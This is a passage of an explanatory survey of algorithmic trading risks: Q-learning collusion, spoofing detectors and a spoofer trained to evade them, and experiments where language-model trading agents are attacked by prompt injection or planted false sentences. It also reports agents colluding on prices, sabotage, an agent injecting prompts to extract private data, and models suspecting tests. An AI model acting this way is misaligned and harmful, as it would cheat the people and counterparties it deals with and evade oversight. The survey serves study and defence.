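Goldstein summarises these results by saying that the algorithms collude when noise is low or high, but not in the middle. The paper itself describes a U-shaped curve, with profits lowest at medium noise, where neither mechanism works well, but above the competitive level throughout.

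Price-trigger strategies disappear at every noise level if there are few information-insensitive investors, because the market maker then concentrates on setting accurate prices and the speculators trade too cautiously for prices to reveal much about their orders. The programs also have to give enough weight to future profits for the threat of punishment to deter them. Under the learning bias, this weight makes almost no difference.

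### Why the victims see no attacker

The same pair of programs takes money from different traders depending on the level of noise. These are the average profits per period, with noise measured by the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders:

| Noise | Each speculator | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders | Market maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 | about 0 |
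| 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 | about 0 |
| 250 | 54.5 | +16 | −125 | about 0 |

Much of this loss comes from the speculators' knowledge of what the asset will pay. Two competing speculators would also have taken about 98 per period from the other traders, and collusion adds about 10.

The victims would find this extra loss very hard to detect. Unlike spoofing, which involves false orders that can be found, this strategy uses only genuine orders, each smaller than it would be under competition. The harm comes from trades that the speculators don't make. In the example, the price rises by 58 cents instead of 67, so an investor who sells gets 9 cents less per unit. To notice this, the investor would have to know both what the asset was going to pay and how much two competing speculators would have bought. The market maker has no reason to intervene, because it breaks even in both cases.

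This is hard to fit into any threat model that describes one adversary and limits its actions. Both programs would satisfy a limit on order size or a ban on cancelled orders, and neither could have caused the harm alone. The loss limit of a market scoring rule holds even when traders act together, but it protects only the market maker.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues deny that there was any agreement or intent. They define collusion by behaviour instead. The speculators must earn more than under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short run at the other's expense. The investor receives 9 cents less whichever definition is used. Brown's objection has more force when noise is high, because the programs then don't respond to each other. Dou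 and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers wouldn't count this case as collusion.

### Programs that plan ahead

The programs in these experiments react to the previous period. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which the speculators' algorithms include a planning module that predicts how today's trades will affect later prices. The market now contains trend followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited means.

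To illustrate what the speculators can gain, suppose a share is worth $100, every share bought raises the price by one cent, and each order fills at the average of the prices before and after it. Trend followers buy 150 shares for each $1 rise.

1. Two speculators buy 50 shares each. The price rises to $101, and they pay $100.50 on average.
2. The trend followers buy 150 shares, and the price rises to $102.50.
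3. The speculators sell all 100 shares at an average of $102. They make $150, or $75 each.

A speculator who did this alone with 50 shares would make only $37.50, so both gain from acting together. But the plan is hard to sustain. Once the price reaches $102.50, each speculator wants to sell first, because the first seller gets 50 cents more per share than the second. Dou calls this time inconsistency. The speculators can also do little to punish a partner if no large bubble forms.

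The planning programs nevertheless learned to coordinate by using a more complex form of price trigger. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that create bubbles and then profit from their collapse. They can also push prices too low and profit from the recovery. In Goldstein's example, the asset's value really does increase, and the programs push the price above the new value and then sell until the price returns to it. Programs without the planning module didn't do this.

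The trend followers trade with many counterparties, and the price rise they follow began with real news. Even if they suspected manipulation, they would see two traders buying on good news and later taking profits, as honest traders also do. Ignoring price trends would protect them from this scheme, much as ignoring the order book protects traders from spoofing, but trend followers by definition keep following the trend.

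### Whether the results carry over to real markets

Goldstein calls the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets because algorithms, unlike people in a laboratory, can't detect that they are in an experiment. But they will still respond to any difference in prices, orders or information, so the results' relevance depends on whether real markets have the features on which the learned behaviour depends. In the collusion experiments, for example, collusion disappeared when the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, even though the programs were unaware of the change.

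Training time is one reason for doubt. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies. At one second per period, that would be between three and a half and 8,500 years of trading on the US stock market. In a commentary on the collusion paper, the economist Hao Yang (2025) asks whether anyone trains trading programs for that long, and whether there are enough observations to do it. Yang also points out that conditions vary between episodes of trading. In the experiments, however, the distribution of the asset's value, the amount of noise and the other investors' behaviour stay the same throughout.

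Dou and colleagues reply that training in a live market would be impractical for this reason, and that hedge funds often train their programs in simulated markets first. This answers the objection about time but raises another. The programs in the main experiments learned to collude by training together, but competing firms would normally train their programs separately, each in its own simulator. The paper's main results don't show whether separately trained programs would collude when they first traded in the same market.

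The programs are also very simple, with a table of 46,500 numbers that is tiny compared with the neural networks a modern trading firm could use. More capable programs might learn faster or escape the bias against large orders, which would reduce collusion when noise is high, but they might also collude better. Dou and colleagues found that giving the programs more past data strengthened the price-trigger strategies, and the planning programs learned a form of manipulation that simpler ones did not. The researchers also warn against limiting the programs' memory as a remedy, which could worsen the learning bias.

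In the collusion experiments, Δ tended to fall as the number of speculators rose towards nine. One outsider who refused to collude could have a large effect. Suppose that in the earlier example, two speculators buy the cartel amount of 125 units each, and a third informed trader buys the amount that earns it the most, which is also 125 units. The price rises by 75 cents, and each of the three earns $31.25, the same as if all three were competing. The original pair would therefore lose all they had gained by buying less. A market that informed traders can easily enter should be better protected from collusion than one with two established firms, unless the newcomers learn to collude too.

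An unfamiliar trader can also cause losses for a program that has learned to trade well. Jafree and colleagues tested a market maker that had trained without any large trader. It had a Sharpe ratio of 129 on its own, but between −92 and −96 against a trader whose orders came to almost twice the rest of the market's volume. The market maker lost money because it couldn't detect the change.

The collusion paper is more cautious than Goldstein's summary. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and their framework as qualitative, and they call for later studies with more advanced learning algorithms and markets estimated from real data. Yang is also more positive about the economics than about the application, and notes that other studies of Q-learning found a similar preference for safe choices. The experiments are good evidence that collusion doesn't require communication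 or intent, but they can't show how common it is on real exchanges. Market data can't easily show this either, because, as Goldstein notes, researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms.

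## Studies of spoofing detection

A spoofer leaves fake orders in an exchange's records, unlike programs that collude through genuine orders. If regulators can find spoofers in these records and punish them, other traders can keep reading the order book. This defence works only if regulators don't accuse too many honest traders and spoofers can't easily change their behaviour to avoid detection.

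### Why spoofing is hard to find

A cancelled order is weak evidence of spoofing, because spoofing depends on the trader's intent, which doesn't appear in order data. Most orders in securities and commodities markets go unfilled, according to *Spoofing* (2019), a Thomson Reuters guide to US law.

The data may not identify the trader. Tao and colleagues point out that a clearing house mainly sees which broker sent an order, and that one scheme may involve several brokers and exchanges.

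Researchers also have few known cases to learn from. Milbank's *Spoofing under US and UK law*, a law firm's note to clients, counts 61 civil spoofing actions by the US futures regulator since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and 15 criminal cases over derivatives against 20 people. One case can contain many thousands of orders, as Coscia's did, but they all come from the same trader's program. A detector trained on them may learn to recognize only that program's patterns. Orders outside the known cases can't be reliably labeled as honest, because they may include spoofing that nobody noticed.

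### Why most alarms can be false

When manipulation is rare, most of the alarms from even a very accurate detector can be false. In a hypothetical market, one in 10,000 order streams (all of one trader's orders on one day) is manipulative, and a detector flags 99% of the manipulative streams and 1% of the honest ones. Among a million streams, it would flag 99 of the 100 manipulative ones and 9,999 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

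In general, if p is the share of streams that are manipulative, r the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

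An investigator could instead wait for repeated alarms. If one trader in 10,000 spoofs every day and the others never do, a trader who triggers the alarm two days in a row has about a 50% chance of being a spoofer, and after three days the chance is 99%. But this assumes that false alarms hit honest traders at random. If a market maker's normal quoting looks like spoofing to the detector, it will trigger alarms repeatedly.

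*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) tests a detector for a kind of manipulation other than spoofing. India's securities regulator had listed 18 days in 2023 and 2024 on which someone allegedly traded bank shares to move an index and profit from options on it. Chen and Hybinette trained a neural network on data from 2022, which contained no listed days, and used data from 2023 to set the alarm threshold. In 2024, the network flagged 41 of 209 trading days, including all 10 on the regulator's list.

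In this test, 24% of the alarms were correct, and the false-alarm rate was 16%. Manipulation was fairly common, occurring on one day in 21. If it occurred on only one day in 10,000, the same error rates would mean that only about one alarm in 1,600 was correct.

The true share may be higher than 24%, because nobody has shown that the unlisted days were free of manipulation. Chen and Hybinette found that the same features drove the alarms on listed and unlisted days, which they consider consistent with an incomplete list. But the network uses only three features, so the same pattern might also appear if it misclassified ordinary market turbulence as manipulation.

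The regulator attributed two of the ten days to a different strategy, steady selling in the last hour of trading. Five of the seven models that Chen and Hybinette tested missed one of those two days. A detector designed around one pattern can therefore miss another, even when nobody is trying to evade it.

### Detectors tested on real order books

Without labelled cases, Tao and colleagues started from the spoofer's profit. They first worked out when an order book is open to spoofing. Take a buyer who might place fake sell orders to push the price down, in a book with the same number of shares for sale at every price. Spoofing doesn't pay if, at every price level,

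2ρμi(1 − i)w ≤ Qρ + ν

The left side is the benefit of the first fake share, and the right side is the cost of the risk that it fills. The symbols mean:

- ρ is the size of the purchase, relative to the shares for sale at one price.
- μ is the average price move, in ticks, when the book is completely one-sided.
- i is the buy side's share of the book.
- w is the influence of orders at this level on the price.
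- Q is the probability that other people's purchases fill the fake order.
- ν is the average number of ticks by which those purchases overshoot it.

Suppose i = 0.5, μ = 0.4, w = 0.2, Q = 0.02 and ν = 0.03. For ρ = 1, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.05, so the book is safe at this level. For ρ = 5, the left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.13, so spoofing pays. A large buyer can therefore profit from spoofing a book that is safe from a small buyer.

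Tao and colleagues looked for actual spoofing by comparing the order book before and after purchases. The spoofer in their model buys with a market order and then cancels its fake orders, so the book is distorted just before the purchase and normal again just after it. They used the book after recent purchases to predict two values for the earlier imbalance, the usual one and the one an optimal spoofer would have created. They marked a period as suspicious if the actual imbalance stayed closer to the second prediction for more than ten readings in a row.

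The method found few suspicious periods when applied to ten stocks on the Toronto exchange over a week in June 2017, except in Toronto-Dominion Bank. That stock had many, but mostly at times when spoofing wouldn't have been profitable. Because the data had no labels, nobody can say whether any of these periods involved spoofing. The method also treats the market's long-run behaviour as honest, so it could miss a spoofer who was active all the time.

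Fabre and Challet also calculated the expected gain from placing each order as a spoof, again without labels, using their neural network's price predictions for bitcoin and ether. By this measure, 31% of large orders over a few days in December 2024 could have spoofed the market. Most of them were presumably honest, so an exchange could use the method to choose which orders to watch, but not to decide which traders to accuse.

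Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, created labelled data by using a script to insert spoofing across the five best price levels of real Nasdaq order books. The order books were for Cisco, Tesla and Intel on 2 January 2015, a day with no reported manipulation. Lin and Yang then used contrastive learning to train a neural network to summarise two manipulated stretches of data in similar ways, and a manipulated stretch and an unmanipulated one in different ways. A second program learned what normal summaries look like and flagged the rest.

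The best version of the network caught 95% of the manipulated orders, and 40% of its alarms were correct. Without the new training method, the same network caught 73%, and 24% of its alarms were correct. Manipulated orders made up 5% of the test data, so the best version must have wrongly flagged about 7.5% of honest orders. At the same error rates, if only one order in 10,000 were manipulated, about one alarm in 800 would be correct.

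The labels are exact, but they cover only spoofing produced by one script, and the network saw examples from the same script during training. The other traders in the data couldn't react to the inserted orders, so the script filled the spoofer's genuine order on schedule, as if they had reacted.

No manipulator in these studies could respond to the detector. The Toronto, bitcoin and Indian data record what traders did before these detectors existed, and Lin and Yang's script never changes. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the detectors would work once spoofers knew about them.

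### A spoofer that learns to avoid detection

In *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman (2020) let the spoofer respond. Their simulated market is much like the one described earlier, and some of its traders learn from the order book. The spoofer buys cheaply, places fake bids to raise the price and then sells, or does the reverse to profit from a fall. In one run, it bought a share at 99,908 and sold it at 100,102. A trader who made the same kind of trades without fake bids sold at 100,044, so spoofing raised the profit from 136 to 194.

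The contest between spoofer and detector has three steps:

1. A neural network, the detector, learns to distinguish the spoofer's order streams from those an honest market maker would have placed in the same conditions.
2. A second network learns to rewrite the spoofer's orders so that the detector mistakes them for the market maker's. It also pays a penalty for changing the orders, which is meant to preserve their effect on the price.
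3. A new detector trains on both the original and the rewritten orders.

Wang and Wellman went through steps 2 and 3 three times. They then ran the rewritten orders through the market again, with the same arrivals and asset values as before, and measured how much of the price distortion remained:

effect = (price with rewritten orders − price without spoofing) / (price with original spoofing − price without spoofing)

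They counted negative values as 0 and values above 1 as 1. These are the averages over 2,048 test cases:

| Strategy | Caught by previous detector | Caught by retrained detector | Effect on price | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofer | – | 100% | 1 | 411 |
| First adaptation | 0.59% | 100% | 0.50 | 362 |
| Second adaptation | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 310 |
| Third adaptation | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | 303 |
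| Same trades without spoofing | – | – | 0 | 324 |
| Honest market maker | – | – | 0.15 | 121 |

Each adapted spoofer evaded the detector it had trained against almost every time, and each retrained detector then caught it every time. Similarly, retraining the Go program KataGo stopped old attackers but not new ones. But the Go attackers kept winning many of their games, while the spoofer lost much of its effect in every round.

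The first adaptation still earned 38 more than the same trades without spoofing, compared with 87 more for the original spoofer. The second and third earned slightly less than honest trading, though the difference could be due to chance. Their remaining effect on the price is smaller than it looks, because even the honest market maker scored 0.15. The fake orders also became more likely to fill. The original spoofer had no unwanted trades while manipulating, but the third adaptation averaged 0.59 each time it came to the market.

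The spoofer becomes less effective because its orders have to suggest unusual demand or supply to other traders without triggering the detector.

The payoffs of the original spoofer are probably higher than those of a typical attempt, because Wang and Wellman kept only 10,944 of 30,000 simulated runs. In these runs, the spoofer traded at the start and moved the price at least ten ticks in the intended direction.

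### What evasion costs

A detector can be useful even if spoofers can evade it. What matters is how much harm they can still do. For a detector D, let

E(D) = the largest effect on the price that any strategy can have without D catching it

If E(D) is small, a spoofer can evade detection but gains little by doing so. A proof that E(D) is below some limit would be a robustness guarantee. Wang and Wellman's experiment gives only lower bounds on E(D), since each adaptation is one strategy that evaded detection. Against the first detector, a spoofer can keep at least half of its effect. Wang and Wellman leave open whether a better strategy could keep more.

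The network that rewrites the orders is not given prices or profits during training. It is trained only to keep the orders similar to the original ones, which is a crude way to preserve their effect.

The regulator in the experiment also gets thousands of labelled examples of each new strategy before it retrains. A real regulator would first have to find these examples, and until then the first adaptation could keep earning 362.

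*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested a spoofer in a simulated market where prices respond to the order book by a fixed formula, so no other trader can become suspicious. The spoofer tries many order schedules and scores each by its gain, minus a large penalty for triggering any of several hand-written detection rules. The gain is how much better the schedule does than it would if prices ignored the order book.

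The table compares the best schedules they found with a simple fixed one, in ticks times lots per session. The fixed schedule triggered alerts in every test session, and the others in none:

| How prices respond to the order book | Fixed schedule | First search | Best of all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response, as a stress test | 12.06 | 9.78 | 9.98 |
| Fitted to Microsoft | 5.86 | 2.84 | 5.03 |
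| Fitted to Intel | 4.32 | 2.00 | 3.32 |

In the first search, evading detection seemed to reduce the spoofer's gain by more than half in the two fitted markets. Larger searches found undetected schedules that kept 86% and 77% of the gain. Much of the apparent reduction therefore came from a weak search, and the same could be true of Wang and Wellman's adaptations. Despite their gains, the schedules from the standard searches typically lost between 16 and 25 per session overall, because they paid the spread on their trades.

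Evasion was harder when Nandi and colleagues used real Nasdaq prices, which vary more than the simulated ones. Schedules that had never triggered an alert on simulated prices triggered one in 16 to 23 of 30 sessions. Repeating the search on real prices lowered this to three or four sessions, but it also reduced the gain by about 70% in the stress test. The gain hardly changed in the Microsoft market, and no gain was detectable in the Intel market. These estimates are rough because there were only 30 sessions and the search was unstable.

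A lack of alerts can also be misleading when an exchange or broker blocks certain orders in advance. One of the rules in *TradeGauntlet* flags groups of orders that add up to at least three times the normal number of shares at the best price. If a separate control rejects anything above twice the normal number, this rule can never trigger. With such a limit, the fixed schedule caused no alerts but still gained 3.04 in the Microsoft market, about half its gain without the limit.

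Nandi and colleagues also trained a simple statistical detector on randomly chosen schedules. It caught all 2,400 test sessions using schedules that had evaded the hand-written rules, and a new search found no schedule that evaded both the rules and the detector. However, the detector relied most on one trait that all the schedules shared, so a spoofer without that trait might be harder to catch.

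The detector wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker that often replaced its quotes, and none of 400 sessions by four other honest programs. Counting alarms over many sessions would distinguish this market maker from a spoofer who was active in every session. But a spoofer who attacked in only one session out of seven, and otherwise traded without triggering the detector, would cause alarms about as often as the market maker.

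## Experiments with language-model agents that trade

A spoofer misleads other traders through orders alone. Traders that run on language models, which are programs that read and write text, also take in news, posts, product descriptions and offers from other agents. An opponent can therefore attack them by trade, using orders, offers and prices, or by message, using false claims or planted instructions. Attacks by trade usually put the attacker's own money at risk, while attacks by message cost almost nothing.

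These agents can also adapt within a conversation by responding to its text, and those that keep notes can carry lessons from one round to the next. Retraining changes the model itself, but none of the experiments below retrain a language model.

### A trader that learns to slant its posts

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) gives a reinforcement-learning trader access to a simulated social media feed. The trader operates in a replay of real Nasdaq orders for nine securities. About every 30 seconds, it chooses how many shares to buy or sell and a mood score between −1 and 1. A small language model, Llama 3.2, turns the mood score into a post about the stock. A second trader, the victim, classifies recent posts as positive or negative and buys or sells accordingly. The first trader's reward is the change in its own wealth, and it is not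 told what the mood score does.

Byrd ran 180 trials with the posts and 180 without. These are the average profits across the nine securities, calculated from Byrd's results for each one:

| Setting | Learning program | Sentiment trader |
|---|---|---|
| Each trader alone | $518 | $11 |
| Both in one market, no posts by the program | $533 | −$17 |
| Both in one market, with posts | $803 | −$20 |

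Trading against the victim added about 3% to the program's profit, and posting added another 50%. Byrd concludes that the program learned to manipulate the victim through its posts. But the program gained $270 from posting while the victim lost only about $2 more. The rest of the gain must have come from the recorded orders, which couldn't react, or from chance. Profits varied widely between trials, and the $270 gain has a standard error of about $200 if the trials are treated as independent. Both settings used the same trading days, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. Byrd also tested the program on the same hour of data it had trained on.

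Byrd suggests replacing the victim, which never learns, with a learning trader to find out how much manipulation would make that trader ignore the feed.

### A run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, compared Q-learning programs with language models as investors in a fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can either redeem their share now for 1 or stay. If W others redeem, staying pays

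2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

Here θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. The fund must sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out, so each redemption hurts those who stay. At θ = 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if nobody else redeems and 0.72 if all 29 others do. Below θ = 0.5 everyone should redeem, and above 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

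The Q-learning investors trained in 25 runs of 500,000 rounds each. The language-model investors all used DeepSeek's R1 model with the same prompt. Each made one decision without seeing any past results, and the researchers repeated this three times.

In the middle range, the Q-learners all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. Some language models redeemed while others stayed, because they made different predictions about the other investors despite having identical instructions. The researchers then let the fund fail with some probability, without changing the average payoff. The language models behaved almost as before, but the Q-learners now redeemed even at values of θ where staying was better whatever the others did. They had learned to avoid staying after a few losses, just as the Q-learning speculators in the collusion experiments had learned to avoid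 large orders.

Neither kind of investor faced an adversary, but the results suggest where each could be vulnerable. Someone who could cause occasional losses might teach Q-learners to leave a sound fund. The language models responded to information instead. When each received its own estimate of θ, with an error of up to 0.05, they settled on redeeming below about 0.57, the cutoff that theory predicts. If θ is 0.65, all the estimates are above the cutoff and nobody redeems. Someone who could secretly lower every estimate by 0.15 would start a full run, and each investor would get 1 instead of 1.30.

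### Adapting to other agents through prices

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested whether language models adapt to each other when they can see only prices. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and the price depends on their average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the asset's true value, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a bubble can sustain itself for a while. An agent earns up to 1,300 per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if the forecast is off by more than 7.

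The researchers first tested each of 15 models in a market where every trader was a copy of that model, with 6 to 20 runs per model. Five models formed bubbles. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time. When six different models traded in the same market, bubbles formed in 52% of 50 runs, although only two of the six had formed them when trading with their own copies. A model's behaviour among its own copies is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour among different models.

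To study adaptation, the researchers put one newcomer in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles. These are the average earnings per period, over 15 runs for the Gemini market:

| Newcomer | Newcomer's earnings | Earnings of each Qwen agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 |

Both newcomers began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. In its written explanations, Gemini also predicted the other agents' forecasts. It adapted within 50 periods without retraining, far faster than the Q-learning speculators in the collusion experiments.

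Each agent's earnings depend only on its own accuracy, so Gemini took no money from the others. Saxena and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe it as exploiting the Qwen agents. Gemini also had help from its training data, since it sometimes cited the price formula, which isn't in the prompt. The experiment does show that a language model can learn to anticipate other agents from prices. In a market where agents trade for money, a model could use this ability against the others.

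*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) studies 14 models as traders, in markets with 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two. The agents keep notes from round to round on their plans and what they have learned. They tend to expect recent price changes to continue, and they act on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. This could make them easy to manipulate, because someone who pushes the price up can expect them to buy. Prompts that discouraged such habits made bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger. However, none of the agents was assigned to exploit the others.

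### Pricing agents and a misleading sentence

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether language models that set prices would collude as Q-learning programs do. The models kept prices above the competitive level, and changing the wording of the prompt altered how much they colluded. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that testing language models matters because they can start setting prices straight away, whereas Q-learning programs need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them.

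Later studies found similar behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which sellers with a lasting memory divided up markets without communicating. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found that reading their stated reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion. The model with the most faithful reasoning, by one of the study's measures, still charged more than the competitive price. Knudsen (2026), in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, reports that an Anthropic experiment on cooperation between agents led to price coordination and sabotage.

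These agents influence each other through prices. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) also attacked one seller's agent by altering the market report it receives, without giving it any instructions. Some changes affected only the format or order of rivals' prices. Others added a sentence such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand", although demand never changed. Lee and Park tested 12 models in simulated markets with two or three sellers, with 300 rounds per run and five runs per condition.

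They measured the effect using the collusion index Δ, where 0 again means competitive profits and 1 means cartel profits. With two sellers, the sentence about weak demand reduced Δ by 3.69 for Gemma-9B, 2.76 for Llama-8B and 2.70 for Mistral-7B. Larger models weren't always safer, as the effect was still 1.88 for Llama-70B. Among the Qwen models, it rose from 0.72 at 7 billion parameters to 1.39 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.35 at 72 billion.

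For Gemma-9B, this means the sellers' average profit fell from about 0.21 per round to a loss of about 0.22. The target can lose at most 0.50 per round, because each unit costs $1 to make, the lowest possible price is 50 cents and total sales never exceed one unit. The rival therefore earned at most about 0.07, so the attack must have hurt it too. The false sentence works as sabotage, but a rival who wants profit would have no reason to use it. Changes in format could be more useful to such a rival. For Llama-8B, they raised Δ by an average of 1.28, although this figure doesn't show how the sellers shared the gain.

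Deleting the added line before the agent reads it eliminated the effect, but would also remove true commentary. Limiting how far the agent could move its price protected it only partly. The attacker needs access to the target's market report, perhaps through a company that supplies price data. Nobody has shown that competitors use this attack in real markets.

### Buyers under attack

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or a contractor, exchange messages with businesses' agents, and pay. The markets have either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. With ideal search results, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers.

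To test attacks by message, the researchers put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injection into some business descriptions. Prompt injection is text designed to pass for an instruction to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attacks. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the business that used it.

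A seller could also take advantage of these buyers without making false claims. Every model chose the first offer it received 60–100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant to messages, chose the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore win customers by replying faster instead of offering a better deal. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, their customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A seller might therefore gain by flooding the listings.

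No agent in these experiments had to learn from past transactions. A business that adjusted its descriptions after each failed sale might find messages that work on Sonnet 4.5, and a customer's agent that remembered bad purchases might stop taking the first offer.

### Trials with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees, who each had a $100 budget. The agents haggled in ordinary language and couldn't consult the employees. In the run that the employees honored by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

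Anthropic also compared a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Two of the four runs used only Opus, and the other two assigned each person one of the models at random. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

People represented by Haiku mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals just as fair as Opus users rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The price gap comes from deals that nobody carried out, because every agent in the run with real exchanges used Opus. The agents adjusted to each other's offers while haggling, but Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially adversarial.

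In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. After a short chat, an agent's ranking of two books matched its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, while some cooperative agents accepted books their owners wanted less so that everyone would get one.

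The same report describes more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents, over matters such as job contracts and leases. In one of them, an agent used prompt injection to try to make its opponent reveal private information. Agents themselves can therefore attack each other through messages, though a single example doesn't show how often they do.

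Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* used messages to persuade an AI shopkeeper to give away its entire stock of real goods, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

### From trading to other agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of AI agents to emerge, closely connected to the human one. Arguably, these agents will be at least as easy to exploit as trading programs, because opponents can query or copy the model an agent uses, many agents will share a model and its weaknesses, and signals other than prices can also mislead them.

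Opponents can get access to many of the models. Anyone can download Qwen or Llama and try attacks on them at little cost, much as researchers trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. But the deployed agent also has a private prompt and perhaps a memory, which the attacker's copy lacks. The wording of a prompt can change how far pricing agents collude, so an attack that works on the copy may fail on the agent. In the fund experiment, even identical prompts led to different decisions. An attacker may still succeed by knowing how a model usually behaves, just as the theorems on mean-based learners don't require knowledge of the exact algorithm. None of these experiments trained an attacker on a copy and then tested it on a separately deployed agent.

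A shared model makes it more likely that many agents will fail together. Suppose a planted sentence works on one model in ten. If 1,000 buyers are spread evenly over ten models, the sentence will work on about 100 of them. If they all use one model, chosen at random, there is a 10% chance that it will work on all 1,000. Lee and Park's results support using a variety of models, since the same sentence had ten times as much effect on Gemma-9B as on the largest Qwen model.

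Variety among agents doesn't protect against everything. Every model in *Magentic Marketplace* favoured the first offer, and the mixed markets in *Machine Spirits* were much less stable than markets with only Gemini. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that studies of collusion usually assume nearly identical agents, while real firms use different models, prompts and information, so these studies may overstate how easily agents in real markets would collude.

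The claim about additional signals has the strongest support. Prompt injection redirected every payment some buyers made, and one false sentence turned a pricing agent's profits into losses. A guarantee limited to orders and prices does not cover such attacks. More signals can also help an agent check a claim against other evidence. Ignoring all messages would stop these attacks but, like ignoring the order book, would also discard honest information.

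If something outside the model limits what the agent can spend or give away, that limit holds no matter what anyone tells the agent. An agent with access to $100 can't lose more than $100, just as a market scoring rule caps the market maker's loss.

### Reasoning, refusing and leaving

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model can ask why someone is making an offer. It can also refuse a suspicious request or leave the market. These abilities are a serious reason not to treat it like a simple trading program, and Sonnet 4.5's resistance to manipulative descriptions shows that they can work.

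But these defenses work only when something looks suspicious. Sonnet 4.5 still took the first offer, and Lee and Park's false sentence contained no instruction that an agent could refuse. The owners represented by Haiku didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. An attacker can also reason about motives, and Gemini's attempts to predict the other agents made bubbles sharper. An agent that distrusts everyone, however, makes few deals. Anthropic is considering how wary its agents should be of each other, according to 凤凰网.

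Leaving protects an agent from further losses, but it can hurt others. In the fund experiment, leaving causes the run. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest that circuit breakers, which halt trading temporarily, could help limit such withdrawals.

### Agents that suspect a test

Goldstein argued for simulations on the grounds that algorithms can't tell a simulated market from a real one. However, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that recent language models often suspect they are being tested. That finding comes from safety tests, not market experiments, but Saxena and colleagues found that several of the models in their market experiment recognised the study it was based on.

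An agent that suspects it is being tested might behave more honestly than it would with real customers, in which case experiments would understate the danger. It might instead treat the market as a game and be more ruthless, since nobody would get hurt. Using real goods makes a trial more realistic, but agents may still suspect a test. Most of these experiments used models that are now at least a year old, and newer models may be harder to fool and better at fooling others.

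## Cases and official reports from real markets

Traders have exploited other people's trading programs on real markets too. Court cases describe how a few of them did it, and financial supervisors' reports give some idea of how much trading firms already leave to AI.

### The Timber Hill case

Timber Hill, a unit of the US broker Interactive Brokers, ran a program that quoted prices for shares on the Oslo Stock Exchange. Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, worked out how it would respond to their trades. Police accused them of using this knowledge to inflate the share prices of three companies between November 2007 and March 2008, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*.

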